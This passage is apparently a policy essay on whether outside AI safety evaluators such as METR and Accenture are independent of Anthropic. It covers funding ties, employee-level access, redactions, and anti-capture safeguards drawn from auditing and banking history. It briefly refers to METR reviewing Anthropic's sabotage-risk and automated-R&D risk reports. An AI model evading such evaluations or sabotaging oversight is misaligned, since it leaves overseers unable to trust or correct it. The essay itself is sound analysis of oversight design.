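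METR's *Featured Research* page states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (units of model use) for evaluations, research and engineering. So the companies do not pay METR's salaries, but they supply resources it would find hard to replace. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

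The replies do not remove the possible conflict, because a foundation can also want its shares to rise. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation, that would be worth up to 7.7 billion dollars, and a 1% fall in the share price would cost the foundation up to 77 million. By comparison, METR had announced 71 million dollars in new funding commitments over six months. A funder with a holding this large has a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, but nobody has shown that any funder influenced what METR wrote.

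Personal ties are easier to establish, because METR disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also says it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated, and thinks many METR employees who deal with Anthropic would have to withdraw under the same rule. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

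METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the suspicion that it protects the company. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support the claim that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) objected, among other things, to a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. If 60% of independent evaluators and 20% of compliant ones would have published such a verdict, an observer who had thought METR equally likely to be independent or compliant would now be 75% confident that it is independent.

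The ties could also lead METR's staff and their friends at AI companies to exaggerate a danger together, because many of them share a belief that AI may be catastrophic. METR's November finding about Anthropic's faster progress is weaker evidence of independence than the review in May. The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but it also supported his argument for a legal speed limit and may have pleased investors two weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

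Accenture has the clearer conflict of interest because Anthropic will fund its work directly, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* confirms. Anthropic gave urgency as its reason and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Critics have misdescribed the arrangement. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying Accenture one billion dollars over five years, but according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least that much in building evaluation capacity.

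Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's products. The two companies announced a partnership for this in December 2025, under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. Their minimum standard is that no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator, reward it for its findings, or have other significant business with it. METR appears to meet all of these conditions, but Accenture fails the last.

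Accenture's size may protect it somewhat from capture. Its annual revenue is about 70 billion dollars, so a fee of 200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of revenue. Executives could afford to lose that fee, but they might not want to lose a supplier whose models their consultants sell. The evaluation work belongs to Faculty, a much smaller business within Accenture, where the contract will matter much more. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Accenture will also evaluate other developers, which should reduce its dependence on Anthropic.

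### How much evaluators have seen

Evaluators' access grew quickly over a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without its redactions, so METR could judge whether the deleted passages mattered. By the following spring, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them.

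On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted information.

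Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels. Evaluators on the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started at this level. Evaluators on the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had become more flexible during the talks.

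METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration shows how redaction rights can limit what the public is able to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study as separate from the embedded evaluators, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The deletions included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

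McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. A company could use the same argument to hide anything embarrassing about its research, but it is plausible here. Even so, the public learned something that Anthropic had not published. METR had read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

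| Overseer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who checks its work | What can end its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The factory | The factory | The regulator, mostly as a formality | The factory hires another |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | A random draw | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The end of the two-year trial |
| Rating agencies | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, often after a loss | The issuer goes elsewhere |
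| Boeing's certifying staff | Boeing, now with FAA approval | Boeing | FAA officials | Boeing or the FAA |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president and Senate | Reactor owners, by law | Congress and the courts | An act of Congress |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors | No outsider with equal access | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outsider with equal access | Anthropic |

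METR's payment arrangements guard against capture better than Accenture's, but Anthropic chose both and can dismiss either. The law Amodei proposes would require a company to have embedded evaluators, but the company could still replace a critical evaluator with a milder one unless someone else made the appointment.

Access also achieves little without authority. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its government supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen much of the trouble but had not made the bank fix it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model needs the right to report it to someone who can stop it.

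### Expiry dates, competing overseers and other safeguards

Making laws expire unless legislators renew them guards against protections that last because nobody gets round to repealing them. But each renewal brings another round of lobbying. If a rule is worth 20 million dollars a year to a firm, a five-year renewal is worth 100 million, so the firm can afford to spend heavily on lobbying for it. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents for ten years, to help a young industry get started. Congress has renewed the limit repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

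Legislators can reduce this problem by giving the clauses of a law different lifetimes. Companies benefit when a duty expires, so they will lobby against renewing it, but when a privilege expires they have to persuade legislators to restore it. An AI law could therefore set short terms for its antitrust exemptions, liability protections and auditors' appointments, and make the duty to test models permanent. Compute thresholds need regular review, but the old threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because otherwise companies could gain by delaying the review.

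With several overseers, the capture of one does less damage. Suppose an auditor misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. Two independent auditors would both miss it 9% of the time, but if they use the same tests or depend on the same funder, the figure could stay close to 30%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving AI oversight to a handful of organisations.

A company with several possible overseers may choose the most lenient. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved from one federal banking regulator to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the banks it supervised and had a reputation for lighter supervision. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Having several overseers is an improvement only if each can act on its own authority and the company cannot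 choose between them. Several overseers also cost more than one, and there are few qualified AI evaluators to divide among them.

Officials can become biased without being bribed, because they hear from the industry every day and from almost nobody else. Representatives of the public can correct this bias. Many American states employ an advocate who argues for customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations and the right to sue. Companies may try to capture that group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

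In AI, the hardest part would be deciding how much information the advocate can see. The advocate needs test results to argue a case, but full access may reveal how a model helps to make a weapon. Governments already handle similar problems with security clearances, but these take months and exclude many of the people who would make independent advocates. The advocate would also slow decisions, which matters if a regulator has to act within days.

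Limits on moving between regulator and industry protect against favoritism toward possible future employers. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue tougher cases. Officials can impress a future employer with skill and toughness as well as with leniency.

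A long ban on joining AI companies would deter many qualified applicants, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or may want to. If a five-year ban kept half of them away, the regulator might become more independent but much less competent. A one-year ban, covering only the companies an official has personally inspected, would remove much of the temptation to soften a report in the hope of a job. The regulator could pay departing officials during that year. If three evaluators with salaries of 500,000 dollars left each year, this would cost 1.5 million dollars annually, far less than the damage from one softened report.

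Requiring a regulator to publish reasons for its decisions makes quiet favouritism harder. If it has to explain why it approved one model and blocked another, a rejected developer can compare the explanations and challenge them in court. Staff who disagreed can also see how their superiors used their work. But publishing reasons delays decisions and discloses information, which is a serious problem when the reasons include instructions for an attack or a method for training better models.

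A possible compromise in the dispute over METR's redactions is to have a second body, such as a court or a legislative committee with technical staff, read the full version and decide whether each deletion is justified. Most trade secrets in AI lose their value quickly, so a law could also require companies to publish whatever they deleted for commercial reasons after 18 months, when competitors would probably have discovered it themselves. Companies could then withhold only the passages that would still be dangerous. An evaluator who had approved a weak argument would know that the evidence would become public.
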